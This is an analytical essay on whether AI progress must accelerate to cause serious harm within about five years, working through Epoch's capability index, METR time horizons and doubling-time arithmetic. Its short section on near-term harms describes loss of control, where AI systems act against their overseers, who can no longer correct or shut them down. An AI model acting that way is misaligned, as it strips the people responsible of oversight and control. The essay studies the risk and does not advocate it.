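# Does AI Progress Have to Accelerate to Cause Serious Harm Soon?

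## Level, rate and acceleration: what the question asks

In late 2026, much of the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) was about whether an "intelligence explosion" was near, in which AI systems would take over the work of improving AI and their abilities would then rise very quickly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, pointed to data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that AI handles far shorter pieces of real research work than the best-known forecasts imply. By contrast, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

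Noah Smith, who writes about economics on his blog Noahpinion, set out both positions in November 2026 and then asked how much the dispute mattered, given how fast AI was already improving without an explosion. His question raises another, which is whether AI progress has to accelerate to cause serious harm within a few years. People misunderstand each other on this partly because they don't clearly distinguish "advanced", "fast" and "faster" in ordinary speech.

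The level of AI capability is what the best AI systems can do at a given date. The rate of progress is how much that level rises per month or per year, and acceleration is an increase in that rate. For a car on a motorway, these correspond to position, speed and an increase in speed. A driver who holds a constant 100 km/h is not accelerating, but still reaches a town 500 km away in five hours.

A kilometre is the same length everywhere on the road, but nobody has found a unit of AI capability that stays the same size across its scale. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability* (2026), argued that test scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, and that talk of acceleration needs a scale with equal steps. So a claim about the rate of progress means little until someone names the scale. Steady progress means a constant rate on that scale. For a measure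 that grows by doubling, it means a constant doubling time, even though each doubling adds more than the one before.

### Thresholds and feedback loops

A threshold is a level of capability at which a particular harm becomes possible or much more likely. AI can reach a threshold through steady progress, without accelerating. Different harms have different thresholds, and nobody knows exactly where most of them lie.

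One of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy concerns the speed of AI progress instead of its level. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the reason. Meeting the threshold is evidence of acceleration, but does not by itself show which harms have become possible.

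Most predictions of acceleration rest on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast transcript, describes a loop in which a company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still.

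The term "recursive self-improvement" has a loose and a strict use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies it to any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human involvement. Recursive self-improvement was under way by late 2026 by OpenAI's definition but not by the newspaper's, since OpenAI described humans as still central to its research and METR found human researchers in control at Anthropic.

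An intelligence explosion is a very rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities "could design even better machines". Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* reprints Good's passage and describes a modern version, in which automated researchers fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

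The loop can run without causing an explosion. Research tends to use up the easy discoveries first. If the remaining ones get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, the loop keeps progress going at its existing rate. Smith considered which of these happens faster to be the crux of the dispute. A single lasting jump in the rate, such as the doubling at Anthropic, also doesn't require an explosion. However, Cotra noted that even holding the higher rate takes ever more help from AI, because the easy discoveries run out sooner.

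### Two measures of the level

Two measures dominate the argument. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Any one benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%, and it barely distinguishes between models at either end.

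Epoch AI's remedy comes from educational testing. An examiner can compare two pupils who sat different exams if enough results overlap to show which exam was harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams. The calculation uses only scores, not release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force progress to look steady. Even so, the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, rose roughly in a straight line over time.

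The numbering of the ECI scale is arbitrary, so one point has no meaning on its own. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a score of 150. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.

What a given gain looks like in practice depends on the test. Epoch rates two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, as equally difficult, but scores on ARC-AGI climb more steeply with capability:

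| ECI of the model | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

Epoch intends a rise from 100 to 110 on its index, the ECI, to be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score. A highly specialised model can also get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field, so a system could in principle be dangerous at hacking with an unremarkable score. Epoch publishes a separate index for cybersecurity.

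Here, "accelerate" means a further rise from the current rate of progress, which is already the result of an acceleration. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI has measured a rise in the ECI of 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier kind of model. Someone can therefore accept that progress sped up in 2024 and consistently hold that it need not speed up again to do harm.

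METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed more than 800 attempts by skilled people, covering most of the tasks. They then ran AI systems on the same tasks. For each system, they fitted a curve of success against task length and found the length at which the predicted chance of success was 50%.

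Three examples show how much the tasks vary in length. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a short program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run many times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

A doubling means the system can complete tasks twice as long at the same success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released that April, so the increase was slightly more than one doubling. Going from 8 hours to 16 is also one doubling, though it adds far more time. When Epoch launched the ECI, one doubling corresponded to a gain of roughly five points.

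The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though readers often mistake it for the time an AI can work unsupervised. AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% made the horizons in the original study about five times shorter.

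One of the study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), added that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over to AI, because the remaining failures take more human effort to fix. Time horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. The margins of error are also wide. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

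Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that we can learn almost nothing about AI's wider effects from the measure because its tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and biased. That seems too strong when the measure is used to track the rate of progress. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, so the trend can be accurate even if the individual figures are not. Witkin's objection has more force against using the chart to set a threshold for harm, because a long horizon on tidy software tasks does not establish that a system can do an office job or carry out an attack against people who are fighting back.

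### What counts as serious near-term harm

Serious near-term harm means damage within about five years that is large enough to need a national or international response, whether or not it threatens human survival. The time limit matters as much as the size because without one, almost any positive rate of progress would eventually reach almost any level.

The easiest case to picture is probably a wave of cyberattacks in which AI systems find and exploit flaws in common software faster than its owners can fix them, and hospitals, banks or power companies go offline. Governments would have to step in, but most of the damage would be repairable. The Indian Express linked the security worries of late 2026 to several hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents earlier that year.

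A sharp fall in white-collar hiring would be slower and involve no attacker. Employers would find that AI does much of the work they used to hire graduates and office staff for, and they would stop recruiting. Each decision would be lawful and small, but together they could leave more people without work than unemployment insurance and retraining schemes can support.

Loss of control over AI systems is the largest of these harms and the most disputed. It means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct them or shut them down. Some researchers fear that this could be permanent. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists an industry-wide assessment of "near-term risk from loss of control" among the organisation's aims.

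### Necessary, sufficient or aggravating

Three different claims about acceleration often appear together. The first is that acceleration is necessary for serious near-term harm, so no such harm occurs without it. The second is that it is sufficient, so the harm follows once progress accelerates. The third is that it makes the harm worse or brings it sooner.

The claim that acceleration aggravates harm is the easiest to defend. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". 80,000 Hours made the related point that each turn of the self-improvement loop leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one. Even if both are right, serious harm could still arrive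 without acceleration, only later or in a milder form.

The claim that acceleration is enough to cause serious harm is harder to defend, at least for modest acceleration. The rate of progress on the ECI more than doubled after September 2024, yet in July 2026 Smith still found daily life and employment little changed. A full intelligence explosion might be enough.

Whether AI progress has to accelerate to cause serious harm soon depends on the distance left to cover, the current speed and the deadline. A driver who has five hours to reach a town can stay at a steady 100 km/h if the town is 400 km away, but has to speed up if it is 700 km away. For AI, the distance is the gap between today's level and the threshold for a given harm, and it may differ between cyberattacks and loss of control. A person could reasonably think that acceleration is necessary for loss of control but not for serious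 harm from cyberattacks.

Few people say outright that AI progress must accelerate to cause serious harm soon. But people assume it when they argue that no intelligence explosion is coming and conclude that there is little to worry about for some years. Naam's data, if they hold up, support the premise that no explosion is coming. The conclusion also requires assuming that a steady rate of progress is too slow to be dangerous.

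Rejecting that assumption does not show that harm will occur. Crossing a threshold makes a harm possible or much more likely, but somebody must still misuse the capability, employers must act on it, or safeguards must fail. Smith observed in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years, while slightly more Americans worked as long-distance truck drivers than a decade before.

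## How soon a steady rate reaches a given level, and how far the answer depends on the scale

On an ordinary chart, each gridline adds the same amount. On a logarithmic chart, each gridline multiplies by the same amount, so the marks might run 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours, 8 hours at equal spacing. A quantity that follows a straight line on such a chart takes equally long to climb from each mark to the next, so it keeps doubling at a fixed interval. That is exponential growth. If the time horizon is h₀ today and the doubling time is d, then after a time t

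h = h₀ × 2^(t/d), or log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/d

The second version is the equation of a straight line. The time a steady rate takes to reach a longer task is the number of doublings in between multiplied by the doubling time.

### From a 27-hour task to a year-long one

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours and the doubling time at 3.6 months. A working month of 167 hours is about six times that horizon, or 2.6 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times that horizon, or 6.2 doublings away. Kwa and colleagues had found a longer doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The last row of the table adds acceleration, with the first doubling taking 3.6 months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before.

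| Doubling time | Wait for a month-long task | Wait for a year-long task |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| 3.6 months, shrinking by 10% each time | 8.7 months | 17 months |

If we count from November 2026, AI would reach year-long tasks in autumn 2028 at the faster steady rate, in mid-2030 at the slower one, and in spring 2028 if doubling times shrink. These dates are calculated from assumed rates and are not forecasts.

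A doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 7 brings forward the date for the year-long task by 21 months. The acceleration in the last row brings that date forward by only five months, and the date for the month-long task by less than one. For thresholds this close, knowing the current rate is more useful than knowing whether it will gradually increase.

In the last row, each doubling time is a tenth shorter than the one before. These times never add up to more than 36 months, so the time horizon would become infinite three years after the start. Kwa and colleagues expect something like this if anyone builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can complete every task human experts can. No task would be too long for it, so its horizon would be infinite, and the trend would have to bend upwards beforehand. An infinite horizon means that the system can do human tasks of any length, which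 is well short of being able to do anything at all.

Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated the effect of both for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a month-long horizon would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the rate they had measured. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, whereas if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

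ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would shift every date in the first row by a little over four months. METR may also have timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, a bias that would affect the doubling time and that ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

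Human timings are also scarcest for long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take. Nobody is likely to time a large group of engineers on year-long tasks, so a measured horizon of one year would rest mostly on guesses.

Cotra made this kind of calculation early in 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts that the long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and that Cotra raised the guess to 24 in case the doubling time had shortened. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was then measured at about 12 hours, and the guess looked far too low. By November the best figure was 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. A single model's result can be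 far from the trend line and still be weak evidence of where the trend is heading.

### How much time acceleration saves

The comparison between steady and accelerating progress has a general form. Let y be the level of capability on some scale, r its yearly rate of progress and a the acceleration. After t years,

y = y₀ + rt + ½at²

If steady progress at rate r would reach a threshold after T years, adding a constant acceleration a raises the level at that date by ½aT². Steady progress would take aT²/(2r) years to gain that much, so acceleration brings the crossing forward by roughly that amount of time.

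Because T is squared, the same acceleration saves about four times as much time when the threshold is twice as far away. For example, a gap of 28 points on the ECI takes two years to close at the current rate of 14 points a year. If that rate rises by 3 each year, to 17 after one year and 20 after two, solving 14t + 1.5t² = 28 gives 1.7 years. The approximation gives slightly less, about 1.6 years, because it converts the extra distance into time at the starting rate of 14 points a year, although the rate has reached about 19 by then.

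| Gap in ECI points | Steady progress at 14 a year | With acceleration of 3 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 months | 5.7 months | 9 days |
| 14 | 1 year | 11 months | 1 month |
| 28 | 2 years | 1.7 years | 4 months |
| 70 | 5 years | 3.6 years | 17 months |
| 140 | 10 years | 6.1 years | 47 months |

The approximation works for spans well below r/a, the time acceleration takes to double the rate, because acceleration hardly matters over so short a time. Here r/a is 4.7 years. Acceleration dominates over much longer spans and the approximation fails, so for the ten-year gap it would give a saving of nearly eleven years.

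The blogger thezvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can make a dramatic difference to dates. The table supports this for distant thresholds, but not for a threshold a year away unless the acceleration is very large. Suppose the whole frontier doubled its rate over the coming year, much as METR found Anthropic had done over the previous one, so that *a* equaled 14. The 28-point gap would then take 1.2 years instead of 2, but the 14-point gap would still take almost nine months instead of twelve. No constant value of *a* describes an intelligence explosion, because the acceleration would itself keep growing.

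The ECI can also be used to check the estimate for the year-long task. Epoch AI roughly equates one doubling with five ECI points, so 6.2 doublings equal 31 points, which would take about 27 months at 14 points a year, compared with 22 months by the direct calculation. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the two measures use almost the same formula.

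### The formula behind both charts

That formula uses the logistic curve, an S-shape that converts any number into a probability. Epoch AI expects a model's score on a benchmark to be

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, sets how sharply the benchmark separates better models from worse ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

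Epoch AI observes only the scores, so it has to infer the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. For example, GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1% on a mock maths competition. GPT-5 got 87% on the competition and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit more than a thousand such results together.

Kwa and colleagues used the same curve for the time horizon:

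chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task and h is the model's horizon. When the two are equal, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, which is the definition of the horizon. So log h corresponds to capability and log t to difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from AI results.

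The ECI should therefore rise in step with the logarithm of the time horizon, and Lewis showed in August 2026 that it roughly does. He also plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed, and the result looked much like METR's logarithmic chart, with the share rising about six percentage points for each doubling of the time horizon. The ECI's gentle straight line and the steep curve of the time horizon in hours thus show nearly the same trend on different vertical scales, which mostly explains why some people find one reassuring and the other alarming.

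*BRIDGE* (2026) inferred the difficulty of tasks purely from which models solved them. That difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of the time humans took to do the tasks, and the horizons calculated from it doubled every six months.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. They found that the relationship was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart.

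### No scale with equal steps

Lewis's objection that talk of acceleration needs a scale with equal steps applies to both measures. Epoch AI intends the ECI to have equal steps, but Lewis replied that the equal spacing comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The choice of curve alone makes little difference to the overall picture. The more serious problem is that the method requires every benchmark to follow the same curve, shifted or stretched. If the curves differ in shape, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Lewis compared this to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because testers defined it that way.

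The time horizon has the same problem, even though it is measured in fixed units of time. Lewis showed what follows if those units are treated as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The 426-minute gap between them is larger than the whole distance from zero to Opus 4.5, so a routine update would have been a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI, including the invention of language models. Dividing every horizon by the same factor, to allow for messier real-world work, doesn't change this, because both distances shrink in proportion. On a logarithmic scale, the update was worth 1.3 doublings, which is a big but believable step.

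Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may have more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs to solve a problem rises steeply as the problem gets harder for them. An adult who knows the times tables can answer a multiplication question instantly, but might need weeks with the textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral maths exam. If the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, then a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty will show exponential growth when its progress is measured in human hours.

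There is still a case for measuring capability in hours, since employers pay for labour by the hour and a system that can take on tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. Lewis granted that this is not a crazy reading, but noted that it has matched experience only loosely. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding them 20% slower with AI to finding them perhaps 20% faster, with many caveats. Judging by that record, his argument against reading hours as amounts of capability seems right, though it doesn't establish that the logarithm of the hours is the true scale.

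### The speed-up of 2024

Lewis also doubted the speed-up that both charts show from 2024, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. He noted that many new benchmarks arrived at about the same time, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. If the tests shifted towards these strengths, some of the apparent speed-up came from that shift.

The benchmarks' slopes fit this account. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentler slope, shows no speed-up.

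The shortest tasks in METR's chart, which take people from 1 to 30 seconds, come from one collection, and most of those over a minute come from another. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two. Lewis found that progress speeds up at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks, and suggested that this happens because a long task is a chain of short ones, so small gains in reliability multiply. If the steps are independent, a system that gets 98% of them right completes a 20-step task 67% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes it 82% of the time.

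Combining the two collections of tasks can produce strange results. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its calculated horizon by about a quarter. This happens because METR fits a single curve to both collections. Failures on easy tasks flatten that curve, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length.

If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon do not independently confirm that progress sped up in 2024, because the same change in testing distorted both. He called the evidence for this far from conclusive, and some of METR's data count against it. When Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks, which also removed the join, horizons doubled about every six months for models from 2023 onwards and about every three months for models from 2024 alone. That is still a speed-up, though it is based on very few models.

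The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found could also have made progress look faster than it was. The best models crossed it between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023, and o1, which had one of 39 minutes at the end of 2024. They would have gained minutes there with little improvement in ability. But the stretch ends at half an hour, so it can't explain why horizons of several hours have kept doubling quickly. It seems plausible that some of the measured growth is an artefact, but much less plausible that all of it is.

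### What a change of scale leaves alone

If capability rises in a straight line on one scale, replacing every score s with 2ˢ turns the line into an accelerating curve but keeps the models in the same order. Other replacements that keep the order produce a curve that flattens out. If the data establish only the order, we can't tell from them which of these shapes is the true one.

Changing the scale doesn't change the date at which AI crosses a threshold, as long as one converts the threshold along with the scores. A horizon passes 2,000 hours at the same moment as its logarithm passes the logarithm of 2,000. In general, if f is any change of scale that preserves order, then y reaches y* exactly when f(y) reaches f(y*).

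*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a practical way to convert an error rate into a task horizon. If a task has n independent steps and a system fails at each with probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds 50% of the time, is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same improvement can therefore appear as an error rate approaching zero or as a horizon growing without limit.

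The table applies this to the worked example, treating each hour of work as one step. The last column gives the hourly success rate a system would need for a 50% chance of finishing a task whose length equals its horizon.

| Months from the start | Time horizon | Doublings so far | Success rate per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 0 | 97.47% |
| 7.2 | 108 hours | 2 | 99.36% |
| 14.4 | 432 hours | 4 | 99.84% |
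| 21.6 | 1,728 hours | 6 | 99.96% |
| 22.4 | 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 99.97% |

Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, steady when measured in doublings, and almost stopped when measured in success per hour. But in every column, AI reaches the year-long task after 22 months. Someone who wants to know when AI will reach a particular ability therefore doesn't need to settle whether progress is "really" accelerating.

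Converting a threshold from one scale to another works only if both scales rank the models in the same order, and some don't. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed tracking models' perplexity before any later training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look much alike on this measure, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more useful. Most of the progress in between came from later training, which this measure does not capture. A threshold in perplexity and a threshold in the ECI can therefore give different dates, and no conversion will reconcile them.

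### Extending the line into the future

The choice of scale doesn't change when a given path of progress reaches a level. But a forecast has to extend the path into the future, and the result depends heavily on the scale used to extend it. If a horizon is 27 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months, then 3.6 months ago it was 13.5 hours. A straight line through those two points on a chart in hours rises by 3.75 hours a month and reaches 2,000 hours in 44 years. On a logarithmic chart, a straight line through the same points reaches 2,000 hours in 22 months.

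The logarithmic line deserves more trust because of its record. Horizons grew roughly exponentially from 2019 to 2025, while a straight line in hours would have failed repeatedly. Lewis's objection doesn't affect this reason, which doesn't depend on equal steps. Although Nguyen and Fithian made corrections to the time horizon, they didn't challenge the exponential trend, and they pointed out that METR's calculation doesn't use release dates. But the record supports the line only within the range it covers, and the 6.2 doublings to a year-long task would take the line well beyond any task on which METR has tested it.

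Another difficulty is that nobody knows where on these scales most harms become possible. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, and partly because a system at that level seemed intuitively likely to transform society. That choice is reasonable, but it doesn't measure danger. According to thezvi, when OpenAI published its perplexity figures, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

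Because growth is exponential, an estimate of the threshold can be badly wrong and still give roughly the right decade. If the true threshold is a task ten times as long as supposed, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about eight months at the faster rate, if horizons are still about five times shorter at that standard.

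The error in the date is much larger if the threshold depends on something the scale doesn't measure. Naam argued that the length of the real research tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If so, a fixed threshold in real work corresponds to a moving point on the chart, and counting doublings will give a date that is too early. METR's original tasks also involved no other agents, whether partners or opponents, and few carried a penalty for a single mistake.

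Lewis advised setting aside general capability where possible and arguing about specific risks in their own terms. For cybersecurity, that means looking at recorded incidents, newly discovered software flaws and the price of insurance. These measures are also hard to interpret, but a rise in any of them is more direct evidence of harm than another doubling on a capability chart.

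## Whether AI progress has been steady or accelerating

The current rate of progress largely determines when AI reaches a nearby threshold, so it matters whether that rate is stable or still rising. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two measures it built from maths tests and from WeirdML. The maths tests ranged from school competition problems to FrontierMath. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code for unfamiliar puzzles.

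### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the older kind, and a third could bend once, at whatever date best fit the data. The other five steepened continuously. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date and so represents a "singularity".

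A flexible curve can be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted scores for the next six months and recorded the error. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process until it reached the present. Like a forecaster, it made each prediction without using later data.

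The choice of models could also distort the result, because a company that spreads one advance over three releases seems to progress faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways and reached the same conclusions each time. One version filled in the days between releases, for example, and another kept only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures, and across those three the pair of straight lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level than their predecessors and then improved two to three times as fast. On any one measure, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well as the straight lines, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

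On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies have not trained them much for such conditions, which may be why the newer training methods helped less. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration cover mostly programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer. That suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for each success. Progress may have accelerated less on work that is harder to check, whether or not new benchmarks created part of the measured acceleration, as Lewis suspects.

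The date and cause of the speed-up are less certain than the speed-up itself. In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that progress on METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. The cause is hard to isolate because, within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power while answering, and had them write out their reasoning. Epoch AI also already knew of the speed-up when it fitted a separate line to reasoning models, which gave that approach an advantage over curves whose bend had to be estimated from the data.

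### One step up or a steepening climb

A single change to a faster steady rate can look like continuing acceleration for years. Suppose the ECI rises by 6 points a year for a while and then by 14. One smooth curve drawn through both periods will keep steepening, and it may pass close to every point. But the two patterns lead to different forecasts. If the rate stays at 14 points a year, the ECI will rise by 28 points over the next two years. If the rate keeps rising steadily by 4 points each year, the ECI will rise by 36.

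A new training method can raise the rate of progress once, but raising it again takes another advance of similar size. Continuing acceleration needs either a steady supply of such advances or a cause that strengthens itself, such as recursive self-improvement.

The fast period could also end. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the faster growth to companies rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning. This spending can multiply many times over when it starts from almost nothing, but once it takes up a large share of all computing power, it can grow no faster than the total. The post therefore predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not yet appeared in November 2026, when METR reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which equals the tenfold yearly growth in the post's title.

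The 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured at the frontier comes from a straight line through almost two years of reasoning models. Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check for any further acceleration within those two years:

| From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 14.9 |
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 9.5 |
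| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 18.2 |

The first two rows show no acceleration. The last two use the same data but start from the second reasoning model instead of the first and divide the period two months later, and they show the rate nearly doubling. Only 13 models set records in this period, and the scores of the recent ones could each be off by about three points. With so few data points, a change in the rate within the last year is very hard to tell from noise.

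Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was clearly above the trend. Epoch AI gave it a score of 174 in its November 11 newsletter, five points higher than the previous record. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162 five months earlier, and at 14 points a year the frontier would have reached about 168. The difference of about six points equals roughly five months of progress at that rate.

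One model above the trend line does not establish a new rate. In late 2024, o1 scored six points higher than o1-mini had three months earlier, but the frontier then rose at under 10 points a year until the following October. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results come in. GPT-5.2's score rose from 152.0 to 153.3 between two versions of the data, so a point or so of any gap may later disappear. Fable 5.2 is a reason to take renewed acceleration seriously, but confirming it would take several more models on the same steeper path.

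### METR's doubling times

METR reported a doubling time of seven months in March 2025 and 3.6 months on November 20, 2026. These figures don't by themselves show that progress is still accelerating, because METR measured them over different periods and on different tasks. A comparison that METR published in January 2026, when it introduced a revised set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, makes it possible to separate the effect of the period from the effect of the tasks. The brackets give METR's margins of error where it stated them.

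| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In the middle column the tasks stay the same, but the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 as the older models drop out. In January 2026, METR's data for models since 2024 therefore already implied a pace at least as fast as the doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) it reported in November. Most of the apparent fall from seven months to 3.6 reflects the speed-up around 2024, and the series shows little sign of another since.

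The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and this alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considered the new tasks an improvement but thought they probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. A reasonable revision of the test can therefore change the doubling time by 20%.

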